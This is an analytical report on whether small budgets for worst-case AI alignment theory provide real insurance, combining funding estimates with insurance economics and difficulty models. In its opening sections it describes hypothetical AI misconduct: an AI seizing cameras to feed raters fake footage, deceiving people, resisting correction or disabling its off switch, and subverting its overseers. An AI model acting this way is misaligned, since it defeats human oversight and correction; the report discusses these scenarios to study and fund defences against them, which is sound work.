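# Whether small budgets for worst-case alignment theory amount to real insurance

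## What is worst-case alignment theory, and why fund it as a hedge?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that follow human intent and remain under human oversight. Developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line, but train a neural network on data and rewards and then check how it behaves. Passing those checks does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the basic case, in which a model does well on its training loss (the error score that training reduces) but still acts unsafely in a different setting. Checking also gets harder as systems improve. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic compares the overseers of a very capable system to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

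Most alignment research is prosaic, meaning that researchers experiment on current machine-learning systems and try to extend what works. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Anthropic defends this approach by arguing that nobody can explore the space of possible systems, failures and remedies through theory alone, and that theorists may focus on problems that never arise. But prosaic methods rely on assumptions about how networks generalise. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several behind the usual training methods, including that progress is generally smooth and that tuning a model for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour.

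Worst-case alignment theory tries to avoid such assumptions. It is mathematical or conceptual research that seeks alignment methods that hold even if an AI is highly capable and training has given it bad goals. Nobody will need it in an easy world, where prosaic methods suffice to align very capable AI, but in a hard world those methods fail and developers need something more fundamental. Some funders who expect the easy world still pay for a little theory as a hedge, meaning spending that is most valuable if the main plan fails. The dispute is over whether such small sums can serve as a hedge.

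### Two meanings of "worst case"

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, tests proposed methods against the worst case. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between inventing a training algorithm and inventing a plausible story in which that algorithm produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule out the algorithm, even if no one has shown that the story is likely.

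An AI might search for plans whose predicted camera footage people rate highly. If it has a better model of the world than the raters do, it may find a plan that takes over the cameras in steps no rater can follow and then feeds them fake footage, which can score higher than footage of any real future. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but it was consistent with everything he knew about the world, so he looked for another algorithm. He expected to end with convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a counterexample rather than a proof of safety.

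In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares this approach to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a scheme that survives this will also work in milder conditions, but a scheme built for milder conditions may not survive an eavesdropper. A misaligned AI provides a more direct reason to assume the worst. Ten smart people who check its proposed actions for traps will probably miss one, since the AI can search for exactly the traps they miss. Shlegeris doesn't extend this argument to the training process, which is not itself an adversary. If dangerous models are rare among those that training might produce, that rarity is real protection. The rarity of harmful actions, however, gives no protection once a dangerous model exists and is choosing its actions. This report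 calls this use of "worst-case" the adversarial standard.

People also use "worst case" to mean a world in which alignment is harder than they expect, and whether to focus on such worlds is a question about where to aim effort. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the amount of alignment progress and d is the difficulty of the problem. The slope of that curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1 or 99 percent. A little progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when the odds are even. On this model, someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should work on worlds that are worse than expected, and someone who thinks it likely should work on worlds that are better. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with concisely distinguishing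 when to believe that things will go badly from when to focus on the worlds where they do.

The adversarial standard and the pessimistic scenario can come apart completely. Research on AI control assumes that a model is actively trying to subvert its overseers and looks for ways to get useful work out of it regardless. That is as adversarial as an assumption can be, yet control researchers run experiments on present models. (The phrase has a third use, which plays no part here: in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* it means work to prevent especially bad outcomes, as a goal separate from alignment.)

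Funding debates mix the two meanings of "worst case". In September 2024 Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields move into AI safety. Kidd argues in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that such research has a low chance of succeeding but might be critical in "worst case" scenarios. These include worlds where early AI systems prove unfit to help with alignment, where capability jumps suddenly, or where human-level AI takes longer to arrive than Kidd expects. More time is ordinarily good news, but it is on the list because slow research is useful only if it has time to finish. The PIBBSS work that Kidd praises includes a proposal to make AI companies liable under tort law, which could matter a great deal in a bad world, though nobody would test it against Christiano's failure stories.

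Kidd's reasoning is sound as a case for neglected research. OpenAI reasoned similarly in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to AISI's fund for outside alignment research. The company relies on iterative deployment, releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from their faults, but OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also calls for work that would matter if today's dominant methods do not scale. Both grants target pessimistic scenarios, but neither donor promised a method that would hold against a hostile AI. A reader who takes "worst case" in the adversarial sense will overestimate what the money bought.

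### The main strands of theory

Agent foundations is the study of what goals, agency, reasoning and correctability are, largely apart from current AI systems. Its best-known problem is corrigibility, or how to design an agent that accepts correction. *Orthodox Problems*, a companion list to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, says that an agent pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. For example, if an agent values a finished task at 10 and shutdown at 0, it gains by disabling its off switch. If it values shutdown at 11 instead, it gains by pressing the switch itself. If it values both at 10, it is indifferent between them and has no reason to keep the switch working.

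ARC works on explaining and estimating what neural networks do. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network, a source of inputs, and a detector that returns 1 when the network's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to estimate the detector's average value over those inputs so that training can reduce it. Running the network on random inputs is impractical if catastrophes are very rare. But suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and someone who understands the network's structure can tell that the three are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Random sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate that probability, whereas estimating each condition separately takes about three million. Real networks have far messier structure, and ARC expects the explanations to be as long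 as the networks and unreadable to people, so an algorithm would have to read them.

Another line of work applies complexity theory, the mathematics of what limited computation can achieve, to debate. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Christiano describes a case where this may fail. An AI learns a model of physics from a great many videos and can infer what is happening off camera. But the search that found the model was too large to break into steps that a debater could show the judge, so the judge cannot learn what the AI has inferred.

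Debate theorists look for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training procedure will make the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low, given enough data and time. Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from AISI and the research group Timaeus set up in 2026, notes that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can, rather than prove guarantees for networks themselves. Whether training can reach the safe equilibrium of a debate is an open question, since a game may have a safe solution that no practical procedure finds.

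Learning theory studies why training produces one network rather than another. Two networks can have the same training loss but behave differently in a new setting, so the aim is to predict which one training will produce. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss. Resolution expects this to show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

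Of these, agent foundations has the clearest claim to being worst-case theory. Alex Altair, who runs the agent foundations group Dovetail, gave "worst-case" as the target of the work in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. Altair added that the work mostly aims to understand the listed problems well enough that others can solve or avoid them, rather than to solve them directly. So agent foundations is still some way from a usable method.

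ARC has a good claim to the worst-case label, because Arb Research applies it to ARC's agenda and ARC's research style comes straight from Christiano's test. But although ARC's ambition is worst-case, it does not seek worst-case proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) objects that a proof must bound every error term at its worst, which makes the overall bound looser. ARC's estimators need only be accurate on average over randomly chosen questions.

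Proofs about debate belong to theory, while experiments in which language models debate are prosaic work, and the same people often do both. Learning theory is the most disputed case. Arb Research puts the work of Timaeus under interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, but still labels it worst-case. Much of learning theory studies how networks learn without assuming an adversary, and Resolution expects some of it to improve ordinary training soon. It seems reasonable to count it as worst-case theory only where researchers use it to limit what training could produce.

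These decisions affect the theory share, which is the money or researchers devoted to worst-case theory divided by a stated total for AI safety. Timing also affects it, because a commitment is money that a funder has promised, often over several years, and can differ widely from annual spending. For instance, the grant in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* includes $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

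### Why an optimist might pay for it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, an early statement of how to plan without knowing how hard alignment is, divides the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques such as RLHF are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's task is to gather evidence of this and warn others so that nobody builds very advanced AI. Anthropic chose a "portfolio approach" that put most weight on the intermediate scenarios because, as in the logistic curve argument, research changes the outcome most there.

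The hard world is closer to Anthropic's "medium-hard" and "near-pessimistic" scenarios than to its pessimistic one. In those two scenarios, a solution exists but iterating on current techniques does not reach it. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is impossible, so no theory will supply a method, though a theorist might still explain why. Anthropic's best bet for the medium-hard case was mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained networks. It saw a place for theory but expected more from experiments.

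Let q be the probability of the hard world. Suppose a given sum spent on theory raises the chance of success in the hard world by t, and the same sum spent on prosaic work raises the chance of success in the easy world by e. Theory is the better use of the money when q × t is greater than (1 − q) × e. At q = 10 percent, t must be more than nine times e, and at 20 percent more than four times. Those ratios are demanding but not absurd, because one more person adds little to prosaic work if many people already do it, while a neglected field may still have its most promising ideas unexplored. A funder can accept this argument while expecting the easy world and without being especially averse to risk.

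*Returning to ARC* (2026), which Christiano wrote on rejoining ARC as executive director, makes a version of this case. It puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single "backup plan". It gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. Starting early matters because a breakdown would probably leave only months or years to respond, while emergencies absorbed most human attention.

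The argument for the hedge is weakest in the easy world, where prosaic methods can work but developers may still apply them badly. In the comments, Christiano grants that this is one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, since takeover could well happen because nobody pushed existing methods hard enough, even though they would have sufficed. The larger that danger, the larger e becomes, and the more a researcher gives up by choosing theory. Another commenter makes the opposite objection, that no technique now in use has a real chance of scaling. For anyone who agrees, theory is no longer a hedge and ought to be a large part of the main plan.

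The inequality can hold even if the theory budget is small. In 2021, Christiano expected applied spending to end up orders of magnitude above theoretical spending even if theory produced a very good algorithm. But the argument assumes that the budget buys some real increase in t, and a research programme may have a critical mass, the minimum combination of people, time and money without which it is unlikely to produce a usable result. Some critics say the small budgets fall below this threshold and are a token hedge, one too small to change the outcome if the main plan fails. Others object that even these budgets have too high an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same people or money, because they draw scarce researchers away from work more likely to succeed.

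## How much AI safety money goes to theory?

Funders rarely report how much of their AI safety money goes to theory, so any estimate has to use figures compiled for other purposes. The most useful come from Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field. One of its grantmakers counted roughly $40 million in a year for mathematical safety research. That is about 11 percent of what the organisation committed in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (training people and setting up organisations). Worst-case theory accounts for only part of the $40 million, and agent foundations for a smaller part.

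### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. By September 2026, the funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

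The public grant lists give different totals. In its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety projects, adds up two of Coefficient Giving's lists for 2025, one of $324.3 million for AI and one of $85.0 million for catastrophic risks more generally, for a total of $409 million. That is more than $351 million because the lists cover a wider range of work. But the AI list alone should also exceed $351 million if it were complete. Because it doesn't, Manifund concludes that the public database understates Coefficient Giving's AI grants. The 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk list also fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million during two weeks of September 2026, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

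The $351 million is therefore the better denominator for 2025, since it comes from the funder and excludes most unrelated work. However, it counts money committed rather than money spent. Coefficient Giving recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Epoch AI will have about $23 million a year to spend, but the full $68 million counts as committed as soon as the grant is approved. When a funder starts making larger and longer grants, its commitments rise faster than the work they pay for.

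### The $40 million for mathematical work

In a forum comment of about May 2026, Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, responded to the complaint that funders discourage ambitious safety research. Nadeau could quickly think of around $40 million in grants from the previous year that met three criteria:

- The grant paid for technical research.
- The researchers were trying to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew the literature on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on alignment theory, very well.
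- They were using mathematical methods to strive for "higher-assurance safety".

Dividing $40 million by the $351 million of 2025 gives 11.4 percent.

The criteria only loosely match worst-case theory. A researcher who bounds a network's average failure rate is seeking higher assurance, even if the bound would not hold against a hostile AI. Someone who works on corrigibility through concepts and examples, without much mathematics, may not qualify. The LessWrong criterion also excludes mathematicians who are new to the field, even if their results are useful. Coefficient Giving has since given $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Many of the people it attracts would fail Nadeau's test at first.

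Nadeau cited the $40 million to argue that any bias against ambitious research could not be very strong, since a funder with a very strong bias would not have spent so much. The figure was not meant to measure theory's share of funding. Nadeau added that there were probably more such grants, that the sum was not necessarily "enough", and that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more. Nadeau counted from memory, so the total is more likely to have missed small grants than large ones.

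The periods don't match either. Nadeau's year ran from about May 2025 to about May 2026, and many of the grants came in its last few months, when Coefficient Giving's commitments were rising fast. A rough correction is to spread the 2025 commitments evenly, at $29 million a month, and take the 2026 total as exactly $1 billion. Subtracting August's $352 million leaves $648 million for the other eleven months of 2026, or $59 million a month. Eight months of 2025 and four of 2026 then add up to about $470 million, and $40 million is 8.5 percent of that. The real months were surely uneven, but the total for Nadeau's year was probably larger than $351 million, so 11 percent is probably a little high for the grants Nadeau remembered.

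Nadeau also did not say how many years the $40 million would last. If the average grant runs for two years, researchers have about $20 million a year to spend. The ratio of commitments approximates the ratio of spending only if theory grants last about as long as the others, and we can't tell from Nadeau's comment whether they do.

The $351 million total also includes a lot of spending that is not research. The mathematical work is 11 percent of the total, but it would be about 23 percent of the research money if half the total went to security and field-building, which is only a guess. Critics and defenders could therefore quote different percentages for the same grants. The total is probably more useful for judging a hedge, because it shows how much the funder could have moved into theory.

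Money is also a poor measure of effort when one kind of research needs much more equipment than another. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. Experiments on large models can use that money, while mathematicians mostly need salaries. If computing budgets rose, theory's share of the money would fall even if no theorist left, so theory's share of researchers could be quite different from its share of funding.

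Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on a public request for technical safety proposals. This is separate from Nadeau's $40 million figure. The request covered many research areas, so the full amount should not be counted as funding for theory.

### What the 2024 figures can tell

Theory may have received much less before this. In October 2024 Thomas Barnes spent a few hours classifying Open Philanthropy's grants for *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024). Barnes took the grants listed publicly under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed those for policy, and sorted the rest into focus areas such as evaluations, interpretability and field-building, and then into five clusters, one of which was theory. Barnes judged most grants by name alone and warned that there were errors.

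Technical grants for 2024 came to $28 million, and 68 percent of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. The remaining $9 million or so covered theory, interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and other work. Scaled up to a full year, this remainder was $10.8 million, compared with $43.4 million in 2023 and $62.1 million in 2022, a fall of almost 83 percent in two years.

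Sorting grants by title is particularly unreliable for theory. Open Philanthropy's grant list includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus, a group that works on learning theory, but the grant is titled only "Operating Expenses". A grant of that size would be about a sixth of the $9 million.

The $28 million and the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for 2024 can both be right. Barnes was writing with two months of the year left, and Open Philanthropy had not yet posted some of the grants it had already approved. It later put its technical safety grants for the year at about $50 million. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the $168 million includes security and field-building, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of its field-building from a separate programme that Barnes's filter left out.

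Theory's apparent share could be several times larger or smaller depending on which of these totals is used. If theory received $3 million in 2024, for example, that would be 11 percent of Barnes's total, 6 percent of $50 million and less than 2 percent of $168 million. The first percentage would match the 11 percent for 2025, even though the amount of money would have risen more than tenfold. The only reasonably safe conclusion is that theory received a small part of a small total in 2024. Grants that Open Philanthropy posted late could raise the amount, but they would have to be very unusual to bring it near $40 million.

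A funder's theory share in a given year may depend as much on who works there as on how likely it thinks the hard world is, so the low figure is weak evidence of a considered judgement against theory. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants as a whole over the previous year or two. When the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent proposals that were ready to fund. Nadeau thought that Open Philanthropy would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory without a colleague, Jake, who knew both areas much better than Nadeau did. Jake improved the call for proposals, suggested projects, and could defend grants that others did not feel able to judge.

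### A longer view of the field

Theory made up a much larger share of AI safety when the field was much smaller. A dataset of 323 documented events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026 gives some idea of the change. Its compiler grouped the events, which include publications, grants and the founding of organisations, into four families of research directions. The "foundations and strategy" family fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

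These percentages come from small totals. The dataset has nine events for 2005–2013, so 67 percent is six events. It has 82 for 2024 to mid-2026, excluding events that only record money, so 6 percent is about five. The number of recorded foundations-and-strategy events hardly changed, even though the later period is less than a third as long. Their share fell because the number of other events grew, including dozens of new organisations, government institutes and laws.

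The "foundations and strategy" category is broader than worst-case theory. It contains agent foundations, but also forecasting, research on what values an AI should learn, and broad philosophical work on humanity's future. One of its six early events is the 2005 founding of the Future of Humanity Institute, a philosophy centre at Oxford. The category also leaves out some theoretical work, such as singular learning theory, which is counted under interpretability in the technical family. The compiler searched the recent years far more thoroughly than the early ones and warned that event counts measure how much was collected rather than how much happened. The fall from 67 to 6 percent is still good evidence that the field shifted towards experiments and policy, but for these reasons it cannot be converted into a share of money.

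In the same dataset, agent foundations was among the directions with more grants relative to papers than the field average, which runs against the usual story that it is neglected. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the compiler counted papers by keyword search. The name "agent foundations" is newer than the subject, so the search may have missed relevant papers that don't use it.

### Other funders

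Coefficient Giving supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, but its lead is shrinking. Manifund lists what each main funder gave that year and what it expects each to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders also give to each other.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
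| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72 percent to 54 percent. If Nadeau's $40 million were all that the funders on the list gave to mathematical safety work, it would be 7 percent of the 2025 total. The true share must be somewhat higher because other funders do support theory, but it is hard to say by how much.

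The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, publishes its decisions grant by grant. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 of that, about half a percent, for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network. This share is a minimum, because other grantees may do agent foundations under less obvious names. Nadeau remarked that $40 million was more than this fund spends, which was true of 2025, but the fund's main round for 2026 came to $63.13 million.

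Some of the funding most easily identified as theory comes in very small amounts. The Corrigibility Research Fund, run by the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for 2026. More than a hundred people applied to its first round, and eight shared $132,000, an average of $16,500 each. By the end of September, the fund had also awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work. These sums are tiny compared with the amounts in most of the rows above, but agent foundations has other sources of money, so the fund's size is weak evidence of the total.

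Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed more than $75 million in 2025 across all causes. Manifund attributes about $60 million of that to AI safety. Longview has said its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but that does not show how much went to theory. ILIAD probably gives a high share of its money to theory because it funds foundational alignment research, but it does not publish the size of its grants.

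Grants databases only partly fill these gaps. Manifund runs one that tracks $3.5 billion in AI safety funding, but Manifund's *Trace* warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses for funders that do not report their donations. The database breaks down only 9 percent of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's money into individual grants. Coefficient Giving's database was still missing its Redwood, Tsimerman and Resolution grants at the start of November 2026, so a theory share calculated from it would have left out the largest theory-related grant on the public record.

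The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, is also paying for 15 small mathematical projects under *Mathematics for Safe AI*. Each can receive up to £500,000, for a total of at most £7.5 million. One tries to formalise the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. This problem is close to the central concern of worst-case theory. Other projects use proofs to verify hardware or the programs that solve constraint problems. These may make AI systems safer, but they do not aim to align an AI that has bad goals.

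ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a stated budget of £59 million. A count of all mathematical safety work would include it, but a count of only methods for aligning a hostile AI might include little of it. The UK's Alignment Project, with £27 million in total according to UK AISI, also covers some mathematics and learning theory among other subjects. Both budgets cover several years, so adding them to a single year's grants would overstate annual spending.

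### What the AI companies spend

The largest gap in the total is safety spending by the companies that build AI. They pay for safety researchers and computing out of their own budgets, so this spending does not appear in any list of grants. A 2023 estimate put it at $32 million a year across four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That figure is based on guesses about how many people worked on safety at each company (5 to 20 at DeepMind, 5 to 20 at OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a smaller London firm) and on the assumption that an employee costs about twice their salary.

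That estimate is far too old to use today. The companies have grown enormously since, and the method probably left out much of the cost of running experiments. It also gave no separate figure for theory. Including company spending would probably lower theory's share, because most of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safety is presumably prosaic, given how they approach alignment. Adding $100 million of purely prosaic spending would lower the 8.5 percent estimate to about 7 percent, and another $100 million would lower it to about 6 percent. If the companies together spend much more than the philanthropists, theory's share of all safety spending could easily be below 3 percent.

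Not everyone agrees that the larger total is the right one to use. Companies need some safety work just to sell a product, and they would pay for it whatever outside funders did. Including that spending makes sense for a philanthropist who wants to know whether the field as a whole has a hedge, but not for one who wants to know how much of the available donations go to theory.

Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so it is unclear how much will go to theory. It once advertised for a programme director in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check computer systems, but has since taken the advertisement down, perhaps because it filled the job or changed its plans.

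### Estimates by definition

The table below covers grants for roughly the year to May 2026, before Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $160 million. If AI safety funding totals $1 billion in 2026, that grant, Tsimerman's $10 million and another $40 million would bring mathematical work to 21 percent of the total.

The low estimates use the $566 million that Manifund's main funders gave in 2025. The central estimates use the roughly $470 million that Coefficient Giving committed in the same months as Nadeau's count. The high estimates use Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025. None of these totals includes the companies' own spending.

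The low and central estimates for all mathematical safety work use Nadeau's figure of $40 million. The high estimate is $60 million, which assumes that Nadeau missed a third of the true total. Nobody has published a breakdown of the $40 million, so the figures for worst-case theory are guesses that it made up a quarter, half or all of the money. Much of the uncertainty in those guesses is about whether to count learning theory.

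The evidence is thinnest for agent foundations. The low estimate includes only the Agent Foundations Field Network grant and the Corrigibility Research Fund's awards, about $0.4 million in total. It is almost certainly too low because it puts Coefficient Giving's contribution at zero. The central and high estimates are based on assumed shares of a tenth and a quarter, respectively, of Nadeau's $40 million.

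| Definition of theory | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent foundations alone | under 0.1% ($0.4m of $566m) | 1% ($4m of $470m) | 3% ($10m of $351m) |
| Worst-case theory | 2% ($10m of $566m) | 4% ($20m of $470m) | 11% ($40m of $351m) |
| All mathematical safety work | 7% ($40m of $566m) | 9% ($40m of $470m) | 17% ($60m of $351m) |

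## How large must a research budget be to work as insurance?

Whether $20 million a year is a lot or a little to spend on worst-case theory depends on how much risk it removes. An insurance buyer pays a premium whether or not anything goes wrong, and the insurer provides a payout after a loss. The policy's cover is the fraction of the loss that the payout repays. For theory, the premium is the research budget, the loss is a catastrophe in a hard world, and the payout is an alignment method that works there. Cover is then the fraction of the hard-world risk that the budget removes.

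Unlike an insurance policy, a research grant doesn't entitle the funder to a result. Researchers have to find a method, finish it before developers build the systems that need it, and get those developers to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that these steps have chances of 30, 50 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed. Theory would then help in 9 percent of hard worlds. Raising the chance of adoption from 60 to 90 percent would help as much as raising the chance of discovery from 30 to 45 percent. So a funder might get more protection by paying engineers to try out a half-finished method than by hiring another theorist.

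People can buy ordinary insurance in any amount. A homeowner who can afford only a tenth of the usual premium can insure a tenth of the house and collect a tenth of its value after a fire. But a tenth of an alignment method may protect nobody, so a small research budget buys a small chance of a complete method, or possibly no chance.

### When the insurer may not pay

Economists have studied insurance that sometimes fails, and their main result is awkward for anyone who defends theory funding on grounds of caution. Doherty and Schlesinger (1990) modelled a buyer whose insurer might not pay. As Peter and Ying (2017) explain in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, the buyer starts with wealth W, may lose an amount L, and pays a premium P to cover a fraction α of the loss. The buyer ends up with one of three amounts:

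- W − P if there is no loss.
- W − P − L + αL if there is a loss and the insurer pays.
- W − P − L if there is a loss and the insurer does not pay.

The last amount is less than the W − L the buyer would have had after the same loss without a policy. Unreliable insurance therefore improves one bad outcome but makes the worst one worse. For someone who greatly fears large losses, the second effect can outweigh the first.

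In a numerical example from *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance* (Schlesinger and Schulenburg, 1987), a buyer has a 20 percent chance of losing about 42 percent of their wealth, and the premium is 30 percent higher than the expected payout. If the insurer always pays, the best level of cover rises from 52 to 95 percent as the buyer's risk aversion rises from 0.5 to 4.5 on a standard scale. If the insurer fails to pay one claim in ten, the best level peaks at about 77 percent when risk aversion is 1.75, then falls to about 52 percent at 4.5.

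Schlesinger and Schulenburg warn against making too much of this effect, which they could produce only with unrealistically high risk aversion and an insurer that defaults unrealistically often. Their concern about the default rate does not apply to research, which fails far more often than insurers do. If the insurer in the example pays only one claim in ten, in line with Christiano's odds for ARC's most ambitious goals, and the premium falls to match, the best level of cover peaks at about 49 percent. That peak comes when risk aversion is only about 1, and the best level falls to 22 percent by the time risk aversion reaches 4.5.

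*A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2011) extends the model to weather policies for farmers, which pay out when a weather station records a drought. Pests or a local storm can destroy a crop without triggering a payment. A buyer who cares only about the worst outcome should buy none of this insurance at any price, since the worst outcome is to lose both the crop and the premium. In a numerical example for maize, Clarke finds that no risk-averse farmer should buy a policy that costs more than 1.75 times its expected payout. There is some evidence that people behave this way. In a randomised trial reported in *Demand for Weather Hedges in India*, Hill, Robles and Ceballos varied the price and reliability of rainfall policies, and farmers bought less when the policies were more expensive or less reliable. Demand appeared to rise with risk aversion and then fall.

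Research is perhaps more like a sprinkler system than an insurance policy, since it is meant to prevent the loss. But Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1991), in *Reliability of Risk Management*, find that the usual links between risk aversion and protection also fail to hold for sprinklers and alarms that may not work. A further problem is that nobody knows the failure rate of alignment theory to within a factor of several. Peter and Ying show that a buyer who dislikes unknown probabilities should buy less cover than one who knows how often the insurer defaults, even if both expect the same rate on average.

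In all of these results, a wasted premium hurts because the buyer needs the money after the loss. A philanthropist's savings may be worth nothing after an AI catastrophe, which limits how far the results apply. Suppose the only two outcomes are catastrophe, with probability p, and no catastrophe, and that a funder values them at u and v respectively. The expected value is v − p(v − u), so any funder who prefers to avoid catastrophe will choose whatever makes p smallest, regardless of their attitude to risk.

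Greater fear of catastrophe can justify moving money from other causes to safety, but not giving theory a larger share of the safety budget, because money wasted on theory might have reduced the same risk some other way. Justifying a theory budget of any particular size requires an estimate of how p falls as the budget grows.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

In essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a simple way to estimate how a budget affects the chance of solving problems like nuclear fusion or an unproved conjecture, where people don't know the required effort to within a factor of ten. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of spending needed to solve it, and that spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, so from the funder's point of view the chance of success rises gradually with the budget.

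The simplest version assumes that D lies between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and that every order of magnitude between them is equally likely to contain it. Mathematicians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that a total budget x is enough is then

ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

for any x between a and b, and zero for any x below a. Every doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the chance of success.

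As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose the lower limit a is $10 million, the upper limit b is $10 billion, and there is a 20 percent chance of a hard world, where only theory can prevent catastrophe. A budget of $5 million is below the lower limit and removes none of the risk. With $20 million, the chance of success is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10 percent, which removes 2 of the 20 percentage points of risk. A budget of $100 million removes about 6.7 points, and $1 billion removes about 13.3. To remove half of the risk, the field would have to spend about $316 million.

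Other work gives these inputs some support. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a 10 percent chance of success per doubling as its baseline for difficult problems, and a range of $10 million to $10 billion implies the same figure. Cotton-Barratt suggests that someone who is really ignorant of a problem's difficulty should put no more than about 30 percent on any single factor of ten. The illustration puts 33 percent on each, which implies slightly more confidence than that.

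Each extra dollar removes the most risk just above the lower limit of $10 million. Another $1 million removes about 0.14 points of risk when the total is $20 million, but only about 0.003 points when the total is $1 billion. The first $10 million removes no risk, however, so even under a model favourable to small budgets, a budget can be too small to be good value. The average cost of removing a point of risk is lowest, at a little over $9 million, when the total is about $27 million (the lower limit times e, the base of natural logarithms). At a total of $1 billion, the average cost is $75 million.

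The x in the formula is the total that everyone has ever spent on the problem, so the effect of a small donation depends on what others have given. A $5 million donation to an empty field has no effect, but the same donation on top of $20 million from other people removes about 0.65 points. Annual budgets also add up. A field that spends $20 million a year reaches $100 million after five years, if it has five years and the early work is still useful by then.

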